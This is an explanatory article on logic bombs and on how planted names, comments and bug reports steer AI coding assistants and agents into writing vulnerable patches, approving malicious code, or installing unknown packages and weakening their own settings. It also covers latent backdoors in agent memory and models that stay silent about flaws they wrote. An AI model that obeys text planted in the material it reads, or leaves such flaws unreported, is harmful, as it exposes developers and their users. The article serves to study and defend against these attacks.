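# Logic bombs and harmless-looking code that leads AI coding assistants to do harm

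## What is a logic bomb, and what changes when an AI assistant reads the code?

In computer security, a logic bomb is code that lies dormant in a program until a set condition holds, then does harm. The term covers both sabotage by employees and malware that waits for a suitable victim. Language models that read and write software have created a related danger. Some code, comments and documentation do no damage when a computer runs or displays them, but lead an AI tool that reads them to write a security flaw or run something destructive. The two can look alike to a victim, since everything seems normal until something goes wrong. Defenders have to look for them in different places, because a logic bomb's harmful instructions are in the program itself, while the other kind of harm comes from what the AI tool does after reading the text.

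### Trigger, dormancy, harm

A logic bomb is code that carries out a harmful action, such as deleting files or sending private data to a stranger, when a certain condition becomes true. This condition, called the trigger, might be a date or the status of a user's account. Until the condition is true, the harmful code stays dormant and the program behaves as its users expect. Under the definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, someone must also have put the code there on purpose.

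A logic bomb is hard to catch because it lies dormant until certain conditions are met. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a collection of Android apps with logic bombs built in for research, gives the example of an app that steals photographs, but only from phones in Russia that have two cameras. An analyst who runs the app in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, will probably not reproduce those conditions and so will see nothing harmful.

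Ordinary software often waits for a condition before acting, as an alarm clock does, so a condition alone doesn't show that code is a logic bomb. *Difuzer* (2021), which introduced a tool for finding hidden behaviour in Android apps, therefore defines a logic bomb in stages. The operation must be hidden and sensitive, then also suspicious, and finally also malicious. The last stage is hard to automate because analysts have no formal definition of malicious behaviour to turn into a rule, so somebody has to judge what the code is for.

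Davis Lu's case shows all three parts in one piece of code. Lu was a software developer at a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, and began to sabotage its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 cut his responsibilities and access. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a press release of August 2025, he wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if the company disabled his credentials in Active Directory, the system that held its user accounts. He named the code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The switch did nothing until 9 September 2019, when his credentials were disabled and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world.

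The official accounts differ slightly on what happened that day. According to the August release, the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the prosecutors in northern Ohio, the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials. In both versions, the code reacted to the state of an account, and Lu did not have to activate it himself. He had also written loops that crashed servers and code that deleted colleagues' profiles. The releases mention no comparable condition for these, so they look like plain sabotage, and only the kill switch fits the definition of a logic bomb.

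A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. His employer had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The kill switch's test and lockout were both in the program, so a careful enough reader of the source code could have found them before it locked anyone out.

### What an assistant reads

A coding assistant is a tool in which a language model suggests or writes code for a developer. The model's only information about a particular project comes from its context, which is all the text the tool gives it for a task. Suppose a developer begins a function and adds a short description of what it should do. The tool fills a prepared template with standing instructions, the code around the cursor, and related code it finds elsewhere. It then sends this text, of which the developer may have typed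 only two lines, to the model, which continues it.

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, examined seven widely used assistants and found that all of them gathered context automatically. Six drew on other files in the project, and two of those, GitHub Copilot and Sourcegraph's Cody, also drew on other projects. The seventh, Continue, used only the current file. None let developers view, limit or log what the tool had gathered. Developers could add files themselves, but they could not use that feature to exclude any. The assistants passed the context to the model as one string with no record of who wrote each part, so a line by a trusted colleague looked the same as one by an unknown contributor.

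Newer assistants, called coding agents, read more and can also run commands, install software and edit files by themselves. An agent works in a loop in which it reads some files, changes one, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Everything it reads is added to the context. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an agent handling an everyday request to refactor a codebase, which means to reorganise the code without changing what it does. Besides the request, the agent reads the project's coding rules, any "skills" (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and the contents of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history.

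Some of these files exist to instruct the agent. NVIDIA describes one common kind, which sets out a project's conventions for AI tools, and notes that agents are designed to treat such files as trusted context. This is sensible as long as the people who can edit the file are trustworthy. Agents also read text from people outside the project. Anyone can usually file an issue (a bug report or feature request) on a public project, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the code-hosting site GitHub, describes agents that read issues to sort or resolve them. The messages a program prints while it runs can also contain text meant for a model, as TechSpot reported of a Java testing library.

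Changes usually enter a shared project through a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it. Part of that review has long been automated with static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it, mostly by applying rules to the code's structure and to the way data moves through it. Many projects now add an AI reviewer, a language model that judges whether code or a proposed change is safe. On GitHub, review agents comment on pull requests, and some can approve them or request changes. An AI reviewer also reads text that static analysers typically skip, such as comments, the wording of names and the contributor's explanation of the change. This text helps the reviewer work out what the code is for, but it also gives the contributor a way to influence the verdict.

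### Instructions that arrive as data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker steers a model away from what its user wants by placing text in material the model reads, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool. It is called "indirect" because the user's request is honest and the attacker writes no part of it.

The attack works because, as *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* explains, applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data into one natural-language context, with no reliable boundary between them. A model may have learned to give more weight to some parts than to others, but nothing in the format enforces that tendency. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this as a recurring problem in computing wherever data and commands share a channel. Software engineers dealt with several earlier cases by keeping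 the two apart in the format itself. Ordinary prose offers no equivalent, because a sentence that describes an action and a sentence that orders it can use nearly the same words.

People and models may also see different versions of the same text. GitHub shows visitors a formatted page, while most agents receive the raw text, which can contain passages that the page does not display. A maintainer can therefore read an issue carefully, find nothing wrong, and give the agent passages that the maintainer never saw.

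Some of these attacks work without giving the assistant any instructions. Štorek and colleagues distinguish their work from prompt injection for this reason. They changed only the code, in ways that didn't affect its behaviour, and found that even renaming a variable could turn a safe suggestion into a vulnerable one. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none in the altered code.

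### Where the harm comes from

In a classic logic bomb, the program itself does the harm. Lu's kill switch, for example, locked out thousands of people without any AI. In the newer case, the code is harmless when run, and the harm comes from what a model writes or executes after reading it. Such code may be a working program whose only flaw is a misleading comment or an unfortunate name.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) divides the files that coding agents rely on into four groups: those that execute, those that instruct, those that connect the agent to outside services and those that extend the developer's tools. A settings file that starts a command when a developer opens a folder belongs to the first group, and it is malicious in the familiar way, because the machine carries out what the file specifies. An instruction file contains nothing to execute, so it is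 dangerous only because of what an agent does after reading it. Both authors work for Google, which sells a product that analyses such files for their meaning, so their case for the product calls for some caution, but the distinction between executing and instructing holds regardless.

The term "logic bomb" is an analogy when applied to the newer case, and researchers have mostly chosen other names. Štorek and colleagues call their attack cross-origin context poisoning. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses "promptware" for inputs that make a language model carry out malicious activity. It describes an attack as a chain of steps from first access to final damage, an idea borrowed from conventional security. The similar-sounding "context bomb" is a defence. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) uses the term for a short text that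 defenders leave in decoy resources to trigger the safety guardrails of an attacker's AI agent.

The closest literal counterpart to a logic bomb is a dormant rule inside the AI system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers a destructive rule, hidden in a model's weights or an agent's stored memory, that later text would activate. Like Lu's code, this arrangement has a trigger, a dormant state and a harmful action. Laboratory studies have demonstrated several of the components separately. The analysis found no documented case of such an implant in an official combination of model and agent, and no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model.

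Harmless code that misleads a model resembles a logic bomb in that it can sit in a project for months without effect until a developer asks for a relevant task. But a logic bomb's condition is exact, and a computer evaluates it the same way every time, whereas a model's response to a passage depends on the model, the rest of the context and the tool's settings. Štorek and colleagues consistently got vulnerable code from Copilot over several sessions, then reported the problem, and the vendor addressed it before the paper was published. Updating a product on another computer would not disarm a logic bomb such as Lu's kill switch.

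The comparison is also weak because NIST's definition requires intention, while a model can go wrong over text that nobody planted. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* relays an example from an Israeli startup, whose researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files that websites publish to guide language models. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to software packages or domain names that no one had registered. Nothing in the account suggests that the site owners meant harm. The researchers registered a handful of the names and supplied packages that contacted their server when run, and the first contact came within an hour.

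### Three outcomes

Harm can reach the victim in three ways, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that readily copies an unsafe pattern into a function may still refuse to run a suspicious command.

The assistant may write vulnerable code. If a developer asks for a feature and merges the suggested code, the program then has a flaw that an attacker can exploit later. The project's history will probably list the developer as the author of the faulty lines. The seven assistants that Štorek and colleagues examined kept no log of their context, and without one an investigator may be unable to learn what led the assistant to write those lines.

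The agent may run harmful code, which does immediate damage using the developer's own access. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* lists stolen credentials, altered authentication files and data sent out of the company among the possible results. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for such agents, distinguishes an injection that tells the agent to do the damage directly from one that tells it to run a harmless-looking script. It also includes a case that needs no injection, where an attacker has already put code into the project or one of its dependencies, and the agent may execute it during normal work, such as running the tests. A person who ran the same tests would suffer the same harm, so this case is closer to ordinary malware than to a misled model, although an agent may run the code with nobody watching.

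An AI reviewer may approve code that is dangerous when run. The text around the code, though harmless in itself, leads the reviewer to approve it. Help Net Security describes malware authors already using prompt injection to try to get AI-powered analysis tools to declare a malicious sample benign. In a software project, the harm from a wrong approval depends largely on whether a person still reads the change. If the AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge it, the harmful code enters the project.

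## How can harmless code lead an assistant to write vulnerable code?

Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs is a meaning-preserving edit, which means it doesn't change how the program behaves. But a language model works from the text of the code, which includes the names. Štorek and colleagues found that models often give different answers to two versions of a program that mean the same thing. A meaning-preserving edit can therefore change what an assistant suggests elsewhere in the project.

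Vendors can't easily remove this sensitivity. Programmers choose names to explain what code is for, and models use that information too. Štorek and colleagues considered removing descriptive names before the model receives the code, but warned that this could make the model's output much worse.

Models show the same inconsistency when they analyse code instead of writing it. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), edits that preserved the code's meaning lowered a score for reasoning about vulnerabilities by 26.7%, or by 14.5% when the prompts included guidance based on a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) proposes using the effect for defence, by rewriting software in natural-looking ways that slow an attacker's agent as it searches for flaws.

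### A renamed variable and GitHub Copilot

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, in a simulated project with no other users. After they renamed a variable in the project's code, Copilot suggested a database query that was open to SQL injection. This flaw arises when a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed. Someone who types a fragment of a command instead of a surname can make the database carry it out, and so read or destroy other people's records. The usual protection is to pass the user's text to the database separately, as data.

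Since February 2023, Copilot had included an AI-based filter meant to block vulnerable suggestions as it produced them, but the flawed query got through. The evidence that GitHub has since fixed the problem comes from the researchers' own later attempts. Such retesting can show that a particular attack has stopped working, but not what GitHub changed or whether a different name would bring the flaw back.

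### What the larger experiment counted

The Copilot case shows that the effect can happen, but not how often. To measure that, the team sent prompts directly to eight models instead of using the products, whose ways of gathering context change quickly. Six were open models with 6.7 to 33 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other two were OpenAI's GPT 4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

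Each prompt imitated what an assistant would send to the model. It contained one programming problem to solve and three solved problems, picked at random from the same collection, which stood in for other code in the project. An automated search then looked for new names in the three solved examples that would spoil the model's answer to the unsolved problem. The unsolved problem stayed the same.

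For ordinary bugs, the team used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ with 164 problems and MBPP+ with 378. An attack succeeded if the model's new code failed at least one test. For vulnerabilities, they used the Python tasks in *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Here an attack succeeded only if the new code passed every functional test and failed at least one security test. In both parts, the team counted only the problems that a model had answered correctly before they changed any names. The attack success rate is therefore the share of those problems for which some renaming led the model to write buggy or vulnerable code.

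The average rate was 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities, which were of 17 types. GPT 4.1 had rates of 81.82% on HumanEval+, 40.69% on MBPP+ and 50% on the security tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did worse on bugs, at 92% on HumanEval+ and 98.42% on MBPP+, and slightly better on security, at 40%. The researchers couldn't explain why GPT 4.1 did so much better on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+.

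A rate of 50% here means that for half of the problems, a long search found at least one renaming that produced a vulnerability, not that half of all renamings do. The security attacks took an average of 4,144 queries per problem against GPT 4.1 and 4,690 against Claude. A programmer who renames one variable is very unlikely to trigger a vulnerability this way by accident.

The security figures also seem to come from very few tasks. Without an attack, the eight models' success rates on the security tasks are all multiples of 4%, which would fit a set of 25. Claude solved 40% and GPT 4.1 solved 48%. If there were 25 tasks, Claude solved ten and the attack succeeded on four of them, while GPT 4.1 solved twelve and the attack succeeded on six. The bug figures are much more reliable because they come from hundreds of exercises.

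Štorek and colleagues call their test conservative because they gave the model only three random examples, mostly irrelevant to the task, while a real assistant would gather more relevant code. But their prompt also told the model to copy the examples' naming and style and to reuse their functions if possible. This instruction might well make a model more sensitive to what the examples contain, and the team did not report results without it.

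To control for chance, the researchers set the models' temperature, which governs how random the answers are, to zero, so that a model would give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. When they raised it to 1 for one open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the vulnerability rate rose from 27.69% to 82.54%. They took this as a sign that real products could be easier to attack. But some of the rise could be due to chance, because at that setting a model may write safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next from the same prompt. A search that makes hundreds of attempts will find some unsafe answers whatever the names are.

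### Flaws that consist of something missing

The vulnerable code in this study contained nothing that looked malicious. Štorek and colleagues print three cases in which a model left out or weakened a protection that it had included before the renaming:

- GPT 4.1 wrote a function that should redirect visitors only to addresses within a given domain. The safe version accepted the domain itself and its true subdomains. The unsafe version accepted any address that ended in the same letters, including a stranger's site with a longer name. The difference comes down to a single full stop.
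- GPT 4.1 also wrote a function that stores text from a user in the header of a web server's response. It dropped the check for line breaks, without which an attacker can add headers or content of their own. This flaw is HTTP response splitting.
- Claude wrote a function that greets users by name. It dropped the step that makes the name safe to display, so a "name" that is really a piece of code could run in a visitor's browser. This is cross-site scripting.

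All three functions work in normal use. To catch the flaw, a developer has to notice that a line is missing and know that the function needed it. This is harder than spotting a strange command, especially for someone who turned to an assistant because they were unsure how to write the function.

The bugs could be just as hard to notice. In one example, Claude wrote a polynomial differentiation function that failed only on constant polynomials. For 48.72% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one of the eight models produced faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

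The edit that leads to the vulnerability is no easier to catch than the vulnerability itself. In the security attacks on GPT 4.1 and Claude, the successful edit changed one name, in fewer than two places on average. A reviewer correctly sees this as a cosmetic change that has no effect on the program. The person who later reviews the vulnerable function sees a small oversight by a colleague. Neither reviewer has any reason to connect the edit to the vulnerability unless the assistant keeps a record of what it read.

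### What an attacker would need

An attacker has to get the edit into code that the victim's assistant will read, which in this scenario requires permission to commit to a shared project. Someone with that access could also insert a vulnerability directly. Davis Lu had enough access to plant his kill switch without help from a model. The indirect route gives the attacker deniability, because the attacker's own contribution is harmless and the flaw appears under somebody else's name.

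The attacker also needs a good copy of the victim's set-up. In the experiment, the researchers knew the model, the task and all the context, and could try new names as often as they liked. A real attacker would have to guess which function a colleague was about to request and which files the assistant would include. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may work in one context but not another, although they consider the Copilot case somewhat encouraging for attackers because the effect carried across files.

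Their tests covered single Python functions, and the only edits they tried were name changes. They did not test agents. An agent's larger context could dilute the influence of one odd name or give an attacker more places to put it, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### Newer models and agents

The models in the study are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 was released in October 2024 and GPT 4.1 in April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Three studies from October and November 2026 each provide some of the missing evidence.

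Newer models write safer code when nobody is attacking them. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, from seven families on all 119 CWEval tasks, in five programming languages, and collected 100 answers per task from each model. In every family, the newest generation produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but every family still produced some code that worked and was insecure. HTTP response splitting, the flaw in one of the GPT 4.1 cases above, remained a problem for most of the models even with no attacker involved. A model that sometimes omits a security check without being attacked is presumably easier to lead into writing vulnerable code than one that never does. But the study did not alter any names, so it doesn't show whether newer models still write safer code when names are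 changed.

In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested renaming on agents. They took Python files from popular GitHub projects, removed some of the code, and asked an agent to complete the files. They kept only files for which the agent had never produced the intended weakness in ten attempts. When they changed only the names in a file, using carefully chosen replacements, six agents running the same mid-sized open model produced the weakness in 22.5% to 56% of attempts.

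In the study's controls, random names led to the weakness in 11.8% of attempts on average and neutral names in 6.6%, compared with 31.1% for the chosen names. So even innocent renaming can occasionally lead an agent to write vulnerable code, though some of those failures may also occur with the original file and have been missed by chance in its ten attempts. The chosen names have a larger effect because of what they imply. Chang and colleagues explain that an agent completing an unfinished file relies mainly on the surrounding names to work out what the missing code should do. If those names imply that some data is already trustworthy, an agent that follows the project's conventions may leave out the check.

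The rate also varied widely when three of the agents were run with ten different models. In the agent OpenCode, it was 75% for one open model and 5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 8.8% to 40% depending on the agent. All ten models were small or cheap, so the study doesn't show how a flagship model would behave. Adding a sentence that told the agent to avoid known weaknesses lowered the average rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and the rate rose in 15 of the 30 combinations of agent and model.

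NameTrap weakens one objection to the earlier study, that an attacker would need a copy of the victim's set-up. For one type of weakness, files prepared with one model caused a different model to give at least one vulnerable answer in 171 of 261 pairings. A pairing counted even if only one of many attempts succeeded, but that may be enough for an attacker who publishes a file for anyone to use. However, the altered names were in the file that the agent had to complete, which is a more direct influence than a name elsewhere in the project. The rates also leave out every file for which the team failed to prepare a working version. The team counted an attempt as successful when a scanner reported the weakness, whereas Štorek and colleagues ran tests against the code.

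Chang and colleagues also tried the older attack on their own files, and it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. But they allowed it 200 queries, and the original security attacks had needed thousands, so the low rate is only weak evidence against the original results.

The best evidence about the strongest agents comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which studies a slightly different problem, where the existing code is itself insecure. The researchers chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory error had once occurred, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary protection.

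All five models tested wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was free of the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The average gap across the five models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. The average gap was only 7.8 points for the three models tested on a separate set of 96 tasks, in which agents built a new web application beside existing ones they didn't need to consult.

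When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the flaw about 70% of the time, but they rarely mentioned it without being asked. GPT-6 Astra never warned about the flaw in its vulnerable solutions, and Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its own. In roughly three quarters of cases, a model asked to explain its choice cited another part of the project that had a similar flaw.

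When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap on the C and C++ tasks widened for all five models, to as much as 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. If older models reacted the same way, the XOXO prompt's instruction to copy the examples' style probably raised the rates that Štorek and colleagues measured.

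The study should not be treated as a replication, because it used insecure code rather than harmless code. A scanner or a careful reviewer could find the original flaw and fix it, and the agents would then have a good example to copy. The cause may also be different. Sun and colleagues describe imitation, and in their web tasks, flaws that had no bearing on the new application made little difference. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues print, the new name has no evident connection with the check that disappeared, which looks more like brittleness than imitation. NameTrap is closer to imitation, since its names suggest a way of writing the code. Better models may have become less brittle while remaining just as likely to follow a project's apparent conventions. If so, arbitrary names would stop working, but suggestive names would still work. This is a guess, and testing it would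 take an experiment on flagship agents in which only the names change.

### Training on the altered examples

Štorek and colleagues found that training models on examples of the attack, known as adversarial fine-tuning, did not stop it. The training was meant to teach the models to ignore differences that don't matter, but renaming still fooled all three models they tested more than 87% of the time. The rate fell from 97.76% to 87.42% for one model and rose slightly, perhaps by chance, for the other two.

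However, the test was narrow. Probably in part because of cost, the team ran it on three small classifiers, which judge whether a C function contains a vulnerability but don't write code. Even before they were attacked, the classifiers answered this yes-or-no question correctly only about 62% of the time. A classifier that has learned so little about what makes code vulnerable is bound to rely on superficial features. The failure is a reason to doubt a quick fix, but it is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve by training a capable model on many versions of the same program.

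*Beyond True or False* offers a hint that such training may already exist and not be enough. In a manual check, a model explicitly recognised the meaning-preserving edits in the code, possibly because of defensive training, but its reasoning about vulnerabilities still got worse.

### Comments that ask for the flaw

Comments are another part of a file that a computer ignores but a model reads. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) asked ten open models to complete unfinished web applications in which a comment described an insecure feature. The models had between 3 and 13 billion parameters and came from the StarCoder, DeepSeek, Qwen, Granite and CodeLlama families. Each completed 700 applications, covering ten types of weakness.

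Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the results contained a weakness of at least medium severity, depending on the model. For 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%. For every model, at least 86% of the vulnerable results in the first set were rated high or critical. When Munir and colleagues removed the detector that relied on known patterns, in case it had been matching the wording of the task, the first set's vulnerability rates dropped to about 62–79% for eight of the models and 46–54% for the other two, still far above the rates for ordinary tasks.

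Larger models and models specialised in code were not noticeably safer. Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do what users ask, also made little difference. Models without it produced vulnerable code 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 84.5% for models with it. The tendency to write whatever a nearby comment describes must therefore come largely from the initial training on text and code, where a comment usually describes the code that follows it.

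The comparison with the baseline overstates the effect of the comments. Every application in the first set passed user text to a sensitive operation, which left far more room for vulnerabilities than most of the ordinary tasks did. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their figures combine the effect of the comment with the effect of the task. A fairer comparison would use the same application twice and change only the comment.

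A bigger difficulty is that the prompt told each model to complete the parts of the code marked by the comments, and the comments openly stated the insecure aim. A model that did so was, at least on its face, following the user's request. The experiment shows that these models seldom object to an insecure specification, but not that they would act on a stray comment in an imported file while working on something else, which is the danger the paper sets out to study. A planted comment of this kind is also much easier to find than a misleading name, because anyone who reads it can see its aim.

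Munir and colleagues did not measure any frontier models. They give one example from a newer system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which in July 2026 refused a direct request for insecure code and then wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. They rightly present this single exchange as only an illustration.

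## How can an ordinary bug report lead to a patch that passes its tests and is unsafe?

Filing a bug report usually requires no permission to change the code, unlike planting a misleading name or comment, and its purpose is to request a change. Some projects now give reports to a coding agent, which writes the fix. If the person filing the report also asks for something unsafe, the agent may add it to the fix, and the project's tests may still all pass.

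### From report to patch

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how automated repair systems usually handle a bug report. After a user submits the report, an automated filter may check whether it looks malicious and whether an agent could handle it. The agent tries to reproduce the fault, often in an isolated copy of the project, and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to correct the fault. The system then runs the project's tests on the patched code. If they pass, it may open a pull request automatically.

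SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues, uses two groups of tests to evaluate a patch. The first group failed before the fix and should now pass, which is evidence that the reported fault is gone. The second group passed before and should still pass, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken something else. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares chosen results with the expected ones. It doesn't show whether other results are correct or how the code behaves on other inputs, such as the rare condition that sets off a logic bomb.

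Such tests are imperfect even for ordinary bugs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of the same kind, cites several studies that found these tests weaker than commonly assumed. Security is even harder to test, because a security requirement is usually that something must never happen by any route, and a test can only try particular routes.

### A download function that works

A hypothetical website lets customers download their invoices. A customer reports that the download fails when a filename contains a space, and suggests recording the full details of each request so that similar faults are easier to trace. The agent fixes the bug and adds a line that writes each request to the site's log. Each request includes the customer's access token, a secret string that proves who they are. Anyone who can read the log can now copy the token and download that customer's invoices.

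The project has four tests for this function:

- A request for a file with a plain name returns the right file. This passed before the patch and still does.
- A request for a file with a space in its name returns the right file. This used to fail and now passes.
- A request for a file that doesn't exist returns a "not found" message. This passes.
- A request from a customer who doesn't own the file is refused. This passes too.

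All four results are accurate, but none of the tests checks the log. Someone who tries the download by hand will also get the right invoice.

A reviewer who checks only whether the patch fixes the bug will approve it. To notice the fault, the reviewer has to check what else the function now does, which values end up in the log and who can read them. The patch doesn't show where the company keeps its logs or who has access to them. A fifth test could check that the token never appears in the log, but somebody would have to think of the danger before writing it.

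The customer in this example may have meant well, since detailed logs do help developers to find faults.

### Patches that are correct and vulnerable

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, call a patch "functionally correct yet vulnerable" if it resolves the reported issue and passes all the tests but introduces at least one weakness listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. In the first version of the study, released in October 2025, they point out that unsafe advice in a bug report may come from an attacker or from a developer who copied it from a bad tutorial, but the agent receives the same text either way.

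They added suggestions to real SWE-bench issues. Each was worded as ordinary developer advice but would lead to one of four weaknesses if the agent followed it. They tested three agents, Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, each with four models: Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They tested each of the twelve combinations only on issues it had solved without the added text. An attempt counted as a success if the patch passed the tests and contained the intended weakness. Each issue got one attempt, so these rates don't depend on a long search, unlike the rates for renamed variables.

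| Weakness | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive information | 15.0% | 56.3% | 37% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0% | 27.4% | 5% |
| Code injection (running a user's text as code) | 0% | 13.8% | 3% |
| SQL injection | 0% | 2.8% | 1% |

The first weakness is the one in the invoice example. Peng and colleagues suggest that attempts to induce it succeed so often because agents frequently add logging for good reasons, whereas they are trained to avoid running a user's text as code.

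The results don't support their further conclusion that more capable models are generally more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average rate, at 14%, but nearly all of that came from exposed information, where the request looked routine and the attack succeeded in more than half of the attempts with every agent. On the other three weaknesses, where the requests looked dangerous, its average was below 0.5%, the lowest of the four models.

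The exposure figures are also the hardest to trust. Another copy of Qwen3-Coder, one of the models under test, classified each patch as vulnerable or not, using the patch and the catalogue's description of the weakness. Whether a log line exposes a secret depends on who can read the log, which a patch seldom shows, so some of the patches counted as vulnerable may have been harmless in practice.

Agents also produced vulnerable patches when nobody had tampered with the issue. The judge found a weakness in 4.3% to 6.0% of Mini-SWE-Agent's correct patches, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.1% of those from the other two agents. If the judge wrongly flagged a few patches in every hundred, that could explain much of these rates, but not the jump to more than 50% under attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) also found poor security without an attacker, in all 12 agent set-ups it tested. But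 its 186 tasks were feature requests for which human programmers had already written vulnerable code, so they are harder than average.

Simple repairs were more at risk than complicated ones. The share of correct patches that were vulnerable generally fell as the agent made more calls to the model. Peng and colleagues think an agent may rely on shallow patterns in easy tasks and have less freedom in hard ones. If that is right, the simple repairs that a team is most likely to delegate without much thought need a closer look.

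In another experiment, the researchers recorded an agent working on a clean bug report, inserted the bad advice near the start of the record, and had the model write the final patch. For flaws that expose information, Kimi K2's rate of unsafe patches was 47.5%, compared with 54.2% in the normal attack. The researchers attribute this to "contamination" of the model's internal state, but acknowledge that they didn't examine that state. A simpler explanation is that the advice was still in the context when the model wrote the patch. Either way, a monitor that checked only which files the agent opened and which commands it ran would have found nothing wrong. Adding a general reminder to write secure code lowered Kimi K2's rate only from 54.2% to 43.3%, while the rate with no attack was 0.8%.

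### Bug reports written to mislead

Peng and colleagues added a suggestion to genuine issues. Przymus and colleagues instead used a small open model to write 51 complete bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. All 13 reports meant only to waste time and computing power succeeded, as did 33 of the 38 aimed at security.

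Of the 38 patches, 11 failed the project's test suite, 3 caused a few extra failures within the number that the project tolerates, and 24 caused no extra failures. Fourteen reports asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix, and half of the resulting patches failed the tests, probably because developers often add a test when they fix a known flaw, and that test fails if the flaw returns. Ten other reports led to test code that could leak secrets from the machine running it, and none of those patches caused a new failure.

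Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, also showed that a valid bug report could lead an agent to write a correct but vulnerable patch. Their attack adapted each report to a particular agent. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, wanted reports that would work on any agent. They built 750 reports from 150 SWE-bench tasks, covering five types of flaw, and tested Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. On average, 51.7% of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. When they reran the earlier attack on the same three models, its success rates were between 18.8% and 26.4%.

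Unlike Peng and colleagues, they kept tasks that the agents couldn't solve, which lowers the rate. Of the patches that passed the tests, between 74% and 83% contained the flaw, depending on the model. They identified the flaw with fixed rules and confirmed it by running the patched code, which is stronger evidence than a model's opinion. But they had kept only reports that had already led another agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add the flaw, so the rate describes reports that an attacker has tried out in advance.

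One model, GPT-5 mini, even fixed more of the issues when the reports were maliciously altered (63.5%, compared with 55.3% for the originals), perhaps because the altered reports gave more detailed guidance. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a malicious report will lead to a visibly poor patch.

Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, but to save money they used only the 206 reports that had already led all three other models to produce working but unsafe patches. Opus 4.5 did the same in 85.4% of these cases, which they take as a sign that better coding models might be more susceptible to such reports. If it had produced no such patches for the remaining reports, its rate over the full set would have been about 23%, well below the other models' rates. The study doesn't show where between those figures the true rate lies.

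### Reports that cause unsafe actions

A report can also do harm before there is a patch to review. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether malicious issues could get three commercial agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, to take unsafe actions. These included installing a made-up package, weakening the agent's own settings, leaving a script to run later, and using up the machine's resources. The agents used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs.

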